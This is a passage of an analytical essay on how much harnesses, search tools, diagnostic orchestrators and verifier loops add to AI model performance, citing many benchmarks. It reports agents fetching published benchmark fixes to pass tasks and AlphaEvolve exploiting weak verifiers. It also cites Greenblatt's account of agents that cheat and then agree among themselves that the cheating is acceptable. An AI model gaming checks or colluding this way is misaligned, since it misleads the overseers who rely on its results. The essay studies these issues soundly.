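HAL's tests were fairly controlled, since one team ran the same models on the same tasks. The tests in the previous section, which found smaller differences between harnesses, mainly differ from HAL's in the harnesses they compared. Liu and Han, METR and Arjmandi mostly compared harnesses that already worked well, while HAL often compared a harness built for the task with a general one that sometimes failed almost completely. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, which lists the model and harness separately, shows a difference closer to the smaller ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scored 86.8% in Claude Code and 83.4% in OpenCode.

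The potential gain therefore depends on what people use now. A company whose homemade harness resembles HAL's general one might double its success rate without changing the model, but someone who already uses a mature coding agent would probably gain much less by switching to another. HAL has stopped adding new models, so the largest gaps it shows are for models from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by an awkward harness.

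Web tasks may be an exception to the pattern of small differences between good harnesses. HAL compared two harnesses built for browsing on 300 live-website tasks: SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which controls the browser through automation software. The same model's accuracy differed by 2 to 13 points between them, and with 300 tasks the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, while GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did better in SeeAct. Starace's 28-point gap also came from questions that required browsing. Web harnesses differ in what they let the model see of a page, whereas most coding agents can open the same files from a command line.

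## Search tools: results with and without access to information

A coding agent usually finds everything it needs in one folder, but an agent that answers questions from the web has to find its material first. A search tool can give a fixed model facts that its weights don't contain, but the same tool can make an enormous difference to one kind of question and almost none to another. One of the largest early gains came from a model that its maker had trained to search.

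### How a research agent works

The transfer of the York teams explained £25,000 of the Leeds office's £40,000 overspend. Suppose the finance manager now asks whether higher train fares explain the remaining £15,000. The harness gives the model one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages. The model first splits the question into parts it can look up, such as how much fares rose on the routes Leeds staff use and whether the rise covered the kind of ticket the company buys.

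For the first part, the model writes a short query. The harness passes it to the search engine and returns a list of pages, each with its title, web address and a line or two of text. The model picks a result that looks reliable, and the harness downloads the page, strips out the menus and adverts, and adds the rest to the model's input. The model notes the figure it needs and the page's address. If the page gives only a national average, the model searches again with a narrower query. Once it has the fares, it can run a short program to apply the increase to the ledger. When it judges that it has enough information, or reaches a limit on time or text, it writes the answer and attaches an address to each claim.

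Web pages are long, so an extended search can fill the context window several times. Each time, the harness has to compact the history, which can separate a number from the page it came from.

Commercial research agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an agent that searches, reads text, images and PDFs, changes course when it finds something unexpected, and writes Python code to analyse data. *BrowseMaster* (2025) instead divides the work between two DeepSeek models, one that plans the search and another that carries it out.

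### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from linguistics to rocket science. Developers often publish two scores on it for the same model, one from reasoning alone and one with tools. R&D World (2026) collected these pairs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. The last column of the table divides the gain from tools by the share of questions the model got wrong without them.

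| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain, in points | Gain as a share of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

Even the smallest of these gains is about four standard errors, so chance can't explain them. But they are modest given that search gives the model access to most of the world's published knowledge. The exam's questions mostly need expert reasoning, and if a model can't follow the chemistry in a question, finding a paper on it won't help much.

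Giving Opus 4.8 tools raised its score about as much as replacing it with a stronger model. Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with tools, and Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. This gives some support to the claim that harness gains can rival those from a new generation of models. However, anyone who can use Mythos 5 can give it tools too, and when both models have them, it leads by 6.6 points.

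"With tools" also covers more than search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, lists web search, page fetching, code execution and a way for the model to call tools from within a program. The harness compacted the history every 50,000 tokens and allowed up to 3 million tokens in total, though the average question may have used far less. The 7.9-point gain therefore combines the effects of search, calculation and a lot of extra working time. To isolate search, Anthropic would have to give the model without web access the same code tools and token limit.

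### Having a browser and knowing how to use it

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well agents find obscure information. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), an agent may have to search tens or hundreds of websites to find one answer. When BrowseComp came out, models with fast browsing tools, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, already scored close to the maximum on SimpleQA, an older test of basic facts.

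Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that GPT-4o scored close to zero on BrowseComp even with browsing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored nearly 10% without a browser, and Deep Research scored 51.5%. Browsing let GPT-4o answer simple factual questions but barely helped when a question required a long search. A simple fact takes one lookup, whereas BrowseComp requires the agent to decide which clue to pursue first, recognise a dead end and keep going.

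GPT-4o's score is low partly because BrowseComp was designed to be hard for existing systems. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's creators checked that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the questions. The finished version of Deep Research did well on them.

Deep Research's 51.5% reflects several advantages over GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it for this work, and the company's *Introducing deep research* attributes its skills to reinforcement learning on real tasks that needed a browser and Python. Deep Research also ran on an early version of o3, a much stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, and it probably used far more computation on each question. Isolating the effect of the training would require testing the same early o3 with the same browser but without the browsing training.

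OpenAI's February 2025 results on Humanity's Last Exam have the same problem. GPT-4o scored 3.3%, o1 scored 9.1%, and Deep Research scored 26.6% with browsing and Python. Deep Research's 17.5-point lead over o1 is much larger than any gain in the table above, but the two are different models, while each row of the table compares a model with itself.

This matters for the overhang because training changes the weights. GPT-4o with a browser is a fixed model with an added tool, and it achieved almost nothing on hard searches. Deep Research counts as unhobbling only in Aschenbrenner's broader sense, which includes further training. A user with only GPT-4o and a good programmer could not have closed the gap just by connecting a search engine, although a better harness might have narrowed it.

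### BrowseComp scores in 2026

General-purpose models have since overtaken Deep Research by a wide margin. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a collection of published scores, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% with search, Python and browsing, and GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. In October 2026, Steel.dev listed Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. Human testers attempted 1,255 of the questions and answered 29.2% within two hours, according to Weights & Biases. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the official one, so people got about a quarter of the questions right.

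The harness can still raise the scores of models this capable. R&D World reports BrowseComp results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, each run as a single agent and as several agents working together. With several agents, Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3%, which removed 44% of its errors, and Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. If both models attempted all 1,266 questions, these gains are about 4.6 and 3.1 standard errors, too large to be chance.

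Opus 4.8 with several agents therefore did as well as Mythos 5 with one. This result is easier to interpret than the Humanity's Last Exam result, because both set-ups have web access and differ mainly in how they organise the search. Web search suits the use of several agents because they can follow different clues at once and need to share only what they find. But several agents use more computation than one, and a single agent given the same total computation might have gained some of those points by searching for longer.

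Newer models can also search using fewer tokens. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth as many tokens. A good harness may not be available to everyone who has the model. Kimi K2.6 scored 86.3% as a "swarm" of cooperating agents. Anyone can download its weights, but Steel.dev notes that the swarm runs as part of the developer's hosted product. Someone who downloads the weights would have to build a similar harness to get the same result.

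### Diagnosis with and without an orchestrator

In medicine, doctors often have to get the missing information by questioning and examining the patient. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) object that most medical tests of language models use fixed case descriptions or multiple-choice questions. Their alternative is a simulation in which the model has to work towards a diagnosis step by step.

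Microsoft built a diagnostic harness called MAI-DxO, or DxO. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as a virtual panel of clinicians that can run on any language model. At each step, the panel asks the patient a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis. It also checks the cost and reviews its own reasoning before it decides whether to go on.

*Science* published the full study in October 2026. DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians working alone with reference materials. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with this comparison. Specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases, and none took part. The comparison also can't show what the orchestration adds, because the doctors differ from DxO in many other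 ways.

Begeek's *DxO* (2026) gives the more useful figures, which compare the same model with and without DxO on the hard cases. Without DxO, the model received only a simple prompt.

| Model | Alone | With DxO | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |

With GPT-5, the DxO orchestrator was 47 points ahead of the physicians, but GPT-5 alone was 43 points ahead, so DxO contributed less than a tenth of the lead. Its main benefit with that model was to cut the cost per case by about $3,000, from about $8,400. Most of that cost is presumably for the tests ordered in the simulation, since computing for one diagnosis should cost far less.

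With a simple prompt, the newer GPT-5.5 did about 7 points worse than GPT-5, but with DxO it did about 4 points better. This is a clear elicitation gap, because someone who tested both models with only the simple prompt would have concluded that the newer one was worse. DxO also cost slightly less than GPT-5.5 alone, so its advantage did not come from ordering more expensive tests.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, gained the most from the DxO orchestrator. It still scored lower with DxO than either GPT model did alone, so the choice of model mattered more here than the orchestrator.

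On more ordinary emergency cases, DxO made almost no difference. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Syzov, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Microsoft's researchers explained that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-5.5 still got about 15% of these cases wrong, and DxO fixed hardly any of them. On the hard cases, it fixed more than half of the model's errors. A panel that plans its questions may help less when a few standard tests settle most cases.

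Microsoft plans to test DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Real patients forget things and leave out details, so DxO's careful questioning could be more or less helpful with them than in a simulation.

### When search finds the answer key

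The benefit of search is hard to measure because many benchmarks use published questions whose answers are often online. An agent that finds an answer online gets full marks without solving the problem, and its score looks like evidence that tools make the model more capable.

The developers' own fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early runs with web access for Liu and Han's comparison of coding harnesses, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of the 439 attempts checked (71%). Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. In about half of the 312 attempts, the agent cited the task's own reference number, so it had gone looking for that particular fix.

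The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the tasks for which they had fetched the fix, and 71% of those on which they never used the network. If they would have passed 71% of the first group without the fix, the leak raised the pass rate across all attempts by about 18 points, which is more than most harness effects researchers have measured. The true effect could be larger, because agents may be more likely to look for help when a task is hard. Since Claude hardly ever looked for help, web access would also have distorted any comparison between Claude and the other models.

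Liu and Han discarded all of these results and ran their study offline. A test of web research has to run online, so it must rely on weaker protection. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answers. Confirmed cases were counted as wrong, which may be too strict, because the agent might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. But a blocklist can't cover an unnoticed site, and the reviewing model can make mistakes. Some of the 5 to 11 points that tools add on this exam may still come from leaked answers.

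The problem is milder for the medical cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes its cases with the diagnosis, so a model's training data may include some of them. That would widen the gap between the model and the physicians. It should have less effect on the difference between a model alone and the same model with DxO, because both would have been trained on the same cases.

Outside a test, finding an existing answer is usually the right thing to do. A programmer whose bug already has a published fix should use it, and a manager doesn't care whether an agent calculated the fare increase or copied it from a reliable table. Test scores raised by leaked answers overstate how well an agent will handle unsolved problems, but they are a reasonable indication of how useful search is when a solution already exists.

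### Citations and conclusions

BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam grade a short final answer, but the product people buy is often a long report. OpenAI promises that every Deep Research report comes with clear citations. A citation lets the reader check a claim, but the claim can still be wrong if the cited page doesn't support it or is itself mistaken. An agent can also combine accurate figures badly, for example by comparing a fare increase for one calendar year with spending for a different financial year.

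R&D World gives Mythos Preview's BrowseComp score as 87.9%, while Steel.dev gives it as 86.9%. An agent that read only one of these pages would report that page's figure with a correct citation and no sign of doubt. To settle the conflict, it would have to read both pages, notice the difference and check Anthropic's documents.

People make such mistakes too. When human testers believed they had solved a BrowseComp question, their answer differed from the official one 13.6% of the time, although some official answers may be wrong.

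Small error rates add up over a long report, as they do over a long task. If an agent gets 95% of its claims right and the errors are independent, a report with 40 claims contains two mistakes on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95^40, or about 13%. A reader who has to open all 40 sources to find the mistakes loses much of the time that the agent saved. An agent that scores above 90% on a benchmark for finding single facts can therefore still write reports that need careful checking.

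## Code execution with automatic checking: mathematics, algorithms and science

Readers have to check a long AI-written report for mistakes by hand, but a computer can check answers to some other tasks in seconds. For those tasks, a harness can let the model fail hundreds of times and keep only an answer that passes.

One such task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Good arrangements are hard to find, but a few lines of code can add up the radii and confirm that the circles fit. The harness starts with a simple program that produces a poor arrangement. The model writes a changed version, and the harness runs it, scores the arrangement and stores the program with its score. It then shows the model some of the better programs and asks for another improvement. This loop can repeat thousands of times without a person stepping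 in.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A verifier can pick out any correct answers, so the model and verifier together usually solve the problem. Without a verifier, the 300 attempts are almost worthless, because nobody knows which three or so are right.

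The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. A model might average 1% because it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case 300 attempts at each problem solve no more than a single attempt would. The verifier also has to be very accurate. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, about three wrong answers get through along with the three right ones. If it accepts 5%, about five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

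Building on the best attempts so far can help even more than repeatedly starting from scratch. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and the model finds each one 1% of the time. An attempt from scratch has to find all three at once, which happens once in a million tries. A harness that saves each improvement needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in total. But this only works if each improvement raises the score, because the harness uses the score to choose what to save.

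### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built an early version of this loop, FunSearch, in 2023. FunSearch used small models to rewrite a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of replies, and larger models brought no benefit. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle about large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

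Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole files of code and needs only thousands of model replies. It used two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. At Google, it wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of tuning that had previously taken engineers months.

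On most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's model wrote a program to search for a construction instead of writing one down directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, starting from the best construction so far. A single reply from the model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates, so much of the system's power comes from ordinary computing.

To test what the loop adds, Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of the system on two tasks, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. In one version, the verifier still scored each attempt, but the model always received the same starting program, so it could not build on earlier attempts. This version did clearly worse than the full system with the same computing budget. Results also got worse without background information in the prompt and, on the matrix task, with only a small model.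 Each version ran only three times, and these comparisons don't show how many of the new discoveries the system would have missed without these parts.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They compared its results with a strong model and with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. A harness can therefore make up for a weaker model on some problems but not others.

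The Nikodym problem also shows how much of a model's capability can go unused without the right prompt. The aim is to make a certain kind of point set as small as possible, and without hints AlphaEvolve found only fairly large sets. The researchers then told it that a particular smaller size was possible, without saying how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately came much closer, and it eventually matched the known result in several ways. One sentence closed this elicitation gap, but someone had to know what to tell the model. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it.

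The researchers also had to design the verifiers carefully. When a check tested a condition only at sample points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found answers that met the condition at those points but not elsewhere. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it rewarded near misses. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that only require combining known ideas in the right way, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

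### The loop against plain sampling

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) questioned whether the elaborate loop is necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One method asked the model for many separate programs and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem.

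Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random examples did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. The method with random examples also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget. But on the sphere-packing problem, the simple methods fitted only 438 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while AlphaEvolve had fitted 593.

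How people set up the problem made a bigger difference than the search method. For a constant in an inequality from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This second improvement was about 20 times as large as the first. It is hard to count as untapped ability in the model, because people did the rewriting.

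The full loop helps on some problems. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square, but only with every part of the loop switched on. For 26 circles, a simple baseline reached the same score as the full loop but needed more than twice as many evaluations. On hexagon packing, the small model did worse than AlphaEvolve.

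All of these methods, even the simplest, use a verifier. The evidence that checking helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing which programs to show the model next.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Circle packing has a score that the harness can raise step by step, but most mathematics consists of proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, but it doesn't show whether an idea is promising.

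The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million prize problem was whether smooth motion in these equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports the model, harness and amount of computation used. A month later, the company published results on 372 more open problems. The table compares these results with the Navier–Stokes proof and an earlier step towards it, a proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

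| Result | Model | Harness | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 100 cooperating agents | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes equations | The same model, with more training added during the run | About 10,000 cooperating agents | 88 hours; about 130 billion tokens of output |
| 372 problems in October | Apparently the same model, perhaps with more training | For most results, one agent and one prompt | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |

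The Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff also steered them by giving different groups different versions of the question, moving agents over from other problems after the Euler proof, and showing them that proof. The staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

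Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars. It traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had come close to a solution with the same general strategy.

The October results come closest to testing the same model without the huge harness. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average time as three hours. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this means 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The Navier–Stokes proof used 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens.

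OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It solved 63% of those 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which is a small amount for an open research problem.

These results suggest that most of the progress came from the model, since one agent was enough for hundreds of open problems, though the hardest may need more than one. OpenAI departed from its standard procedure to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. OpenAI would have to give Navier–Stokes to a single agent running the same model to find out what the 10,000 agents added. A stronger solution to that problem in November came from two mathematicians,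 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, so it isn't a test of a plain model either.

According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. The decisive part of the prompt was reportedly an instruction not to give up. As with the Nikodym sets, a few words seem to have led the model to use an ability it already had.

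Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, and should not be credited entirely to the model or the harness.

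It also shows how useful a verifier can be. The Lean proof has 17 million lines, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. No mathematician could have checked a proof of that length by hand in a reasonable time. Independent mathematicians ran the Lean proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the day after the announcement, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

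Without a formal proof, experts have to check the result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, then gave a short version of the proof that people could verify. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete formal proof in Lean, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even with Lean, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

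### Agents that run whole research projects

A research project also involves choosing a question, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean, and no program can fully check any of these. The best-known attempt to automate the whole process is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Its agent generates an idea in machine learning, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper.

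In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers gave one of them an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana's staff judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. People had chosen which three papers to submit, so the result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would do so.

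*The Little Scientist* (2026) tested whether the scientific method helps such agents by comparing an agent built around it with three simpler systems that only propose programs, change them and keep those that score well. The simpler systems did just as well on new data, with their programs scoring about 0.85 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them also produced the best score in the study, although that was the luckiest of many runs. Careful reasoning about hypotheses may have added little because the task already had a clear numerical score.

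Letting the agent decide how to work can help, though. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that can inspect the data, draw charts and write its own tests before it submits an algorithm. On a task in processing scientific data, its algorithm had an error of 0.12 on data not used for development. The error was 0.23 for OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve with a fixed sequence of steps, and 0.50 for another fixed system. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task.

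Noisy scores are a bigger problem in research than in formal mathematics, where a proof that Lean accepts will pass every time it is checked. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy experiments is partly selecting for luck. Gideoni and colleagues also tested systems that automatically design harnesses for competition mathematics questions. The systems tried each candidate only three times on the practice questions, so they often picked one that had been lucky. All of the chosen harnesses did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote over several answers.

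Google researchers ran into related problems when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that detect misuse by reading a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they had to keep correcting the set-up. They started with a small run, found that results on new data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was raising, fixed the cause and ran it again. They still recommend such systems for safety research that can be reduced to improving one or a few numbers.

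### Easily checked work and everything else

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the same distinction for AI work in general. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written at the start of April 2026, he estimated that when results were easy and cheap to check, AIs could often do work that would take a top expert months or even years. The AIs needed somewhat customised harnesses and a lot of computation, but this still cost much less than paying people. They made serious mistakes but recovered because they could see what wasn't working.

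He thought AIs had made much less progress on tasks that are very hard to check or conceptually tricky, such as making good new forecasts about the future of AI. For engineering tasks picked at random inside an AI company and weighted by value, he guessed that the best model matched an engineer who knew the code on tasks of about five hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so the two kinds of task differ by a factor of roughly 100. These are one well-informed person's guesses, given mostly without supporting evidence. They predate the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, although those came in the most easily checked field.

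Even on checkable tasks, a large harness introduces new failures. Greenblatt describes agents that convince themselves a task is impossible, give subagents poor instructions, or cheat and then agree among themselves that the cheating is acceptable. He attributes these failures partly to training that doesn't prepare models for such harnesses, so some of the remaining gain would require changing the weights. But he thinks adding a person who knows little about the task can help substantially, which suggests a better harness could fix some of the failures.

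How much work could benefit depends on how long each check takes. If a model succeeds with probability p and each check takes c hours, finding the first right answer takes c/p hours of checking on average. This is faster than doing the job by hand in T hours only if p is greater than c/T. With an automatic check that takes one second, even a 1% success rate gives a right answer after less than two minutes of checking on average. But suppose the finance manager could work out the Leeds overspend in four hours and needs an hour to check somebody else's explanation. The model would then have to be right more than 25% of the time to save any time, and checking hundreds of explanations would take far longer than four hours.

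Mathematical proofs, faster code, chip layouts and job schedules are easy to check automatically. Laboratory science is often harder to check, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. Most office work can be checked only in part. In the Leeds note, for example, a script could check the sums but not the explanation. Software is easier to check than most office work, but Greenblatt's five-hour estimate is for ordinary engineering at AI companies. A loop of this kind could therefore probably take over only a small share of all paid work today.

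People can build automatic checks for work that lacks them. Google had no verifier for job scheduling, so engineers built a simulator from past records of its data centres, tested the new rule on recent data that had not been used to develop it, and then measured the effect in real use. Building such a simulator takes time, good records and a precise goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, reports that many details of a goal only become clear once the experiments are under way. A poorly designed check can do harm, because the loop will exploit whatever the score leaves out. If a company scores an agent on how many customer complaints it closes, the agent may learn to close them without solving anything.

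## Whether harness gains survive the next model

A company can spend months building a harness for today's model, and next year's model might do the same work from a single prompt. If this usually happens, a harness mainly gives early access to abilities that later models will have without it.

### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

The idea behind this objection goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research in areas such as chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook those programs. Much of a harness is knowledge of this kind. For example, a rule that the agent must write a plan first is an engineer's idea of how to work well,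 and training on enough tasks might teach the model a better one.

Developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into a model's weights, as they did earlier with step-by-step reasoning. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "internalization". A company can also absorb a harness without retraining the model, by running the harness on its own servers as part of the service it sells. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, expects general-purpose harness improvements to move "behind the API" in this way (ARC Prize, 2025).

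Sutton's argument applies to some harnesses more than others. He favoured two general methods, learning and search, and a harness that lets a model make a thousand attempts and keeps those that pass a check is a form of search. Training also can't supply facts that arise after it ends, so somebody will still have to give next year's model the note about the York sales teams, however good the model is.

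The usual reply to the objection is that better models can use richer harnesses. A model gains nothing from subagents if it can't explain a job clearly to them, but a stronger model might direct ten of them. If so, harness gains could grow with each generation of models, though they would come from different parts of the harness.

For very small models, a harness can do some of the work that larger models do unaided. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on an ordinary computer. When the model reports that it has finished, the harness checks the working folder and rejects the report if the checks fail. On 18 tasks, a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 with this harness and 0.271 with the best of three others. With those three, 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90 minutes. The size of the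 gap may be misleading, because Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks. But the checks did help, since switching off five of the six lowered the score by 0.152 in a separate test.

Leading models need much less of this help. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran them in a simple single-agent loop with no task-specific tuning. In 61 of 66 cases on four coding benchmarks, the results matched or beat the developers' published scores for the same models, within the margin of error.

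### Two harnesses across ten models

Hu and colleagues tested the objection more directly by running successive Qwen and DeepSeek models, five of each, in the same two harnesses. One was mini-SWE-agent and the other was OpenCode, a full product. The tasks were 300 software issues from SWE-bench Pro, 70 programs from ProgramBench that the agent had to rebuild, and the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, which require an agent to use an existing software project to complete a task.

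On the software issues, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.00 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle ones most. It made little difference to the oldest, R1, or the newest, V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of the issues in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach a certain level before it can use a complex harness, and that a much stronger model solves many of the same issues without one.

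The 3.33-point fall in OpenCode's lead, from 6.00 to 2.67 points, could easily be due to chance. On 300 tasks, it is a fall from 18 tasks to 8. If a harness swap changes the outcome of 13% of tasks, as it typically did in Liu and Han's study, each lead has a standard error of about 2 points (√(0.13/300) = 0.021), and the difference between the two leads has a standard error of about 3 points. The steady decline across the Qwen models does make the trend more believable.

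The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. In the later tests on all 200 programs, OpenCode led by 8.80 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

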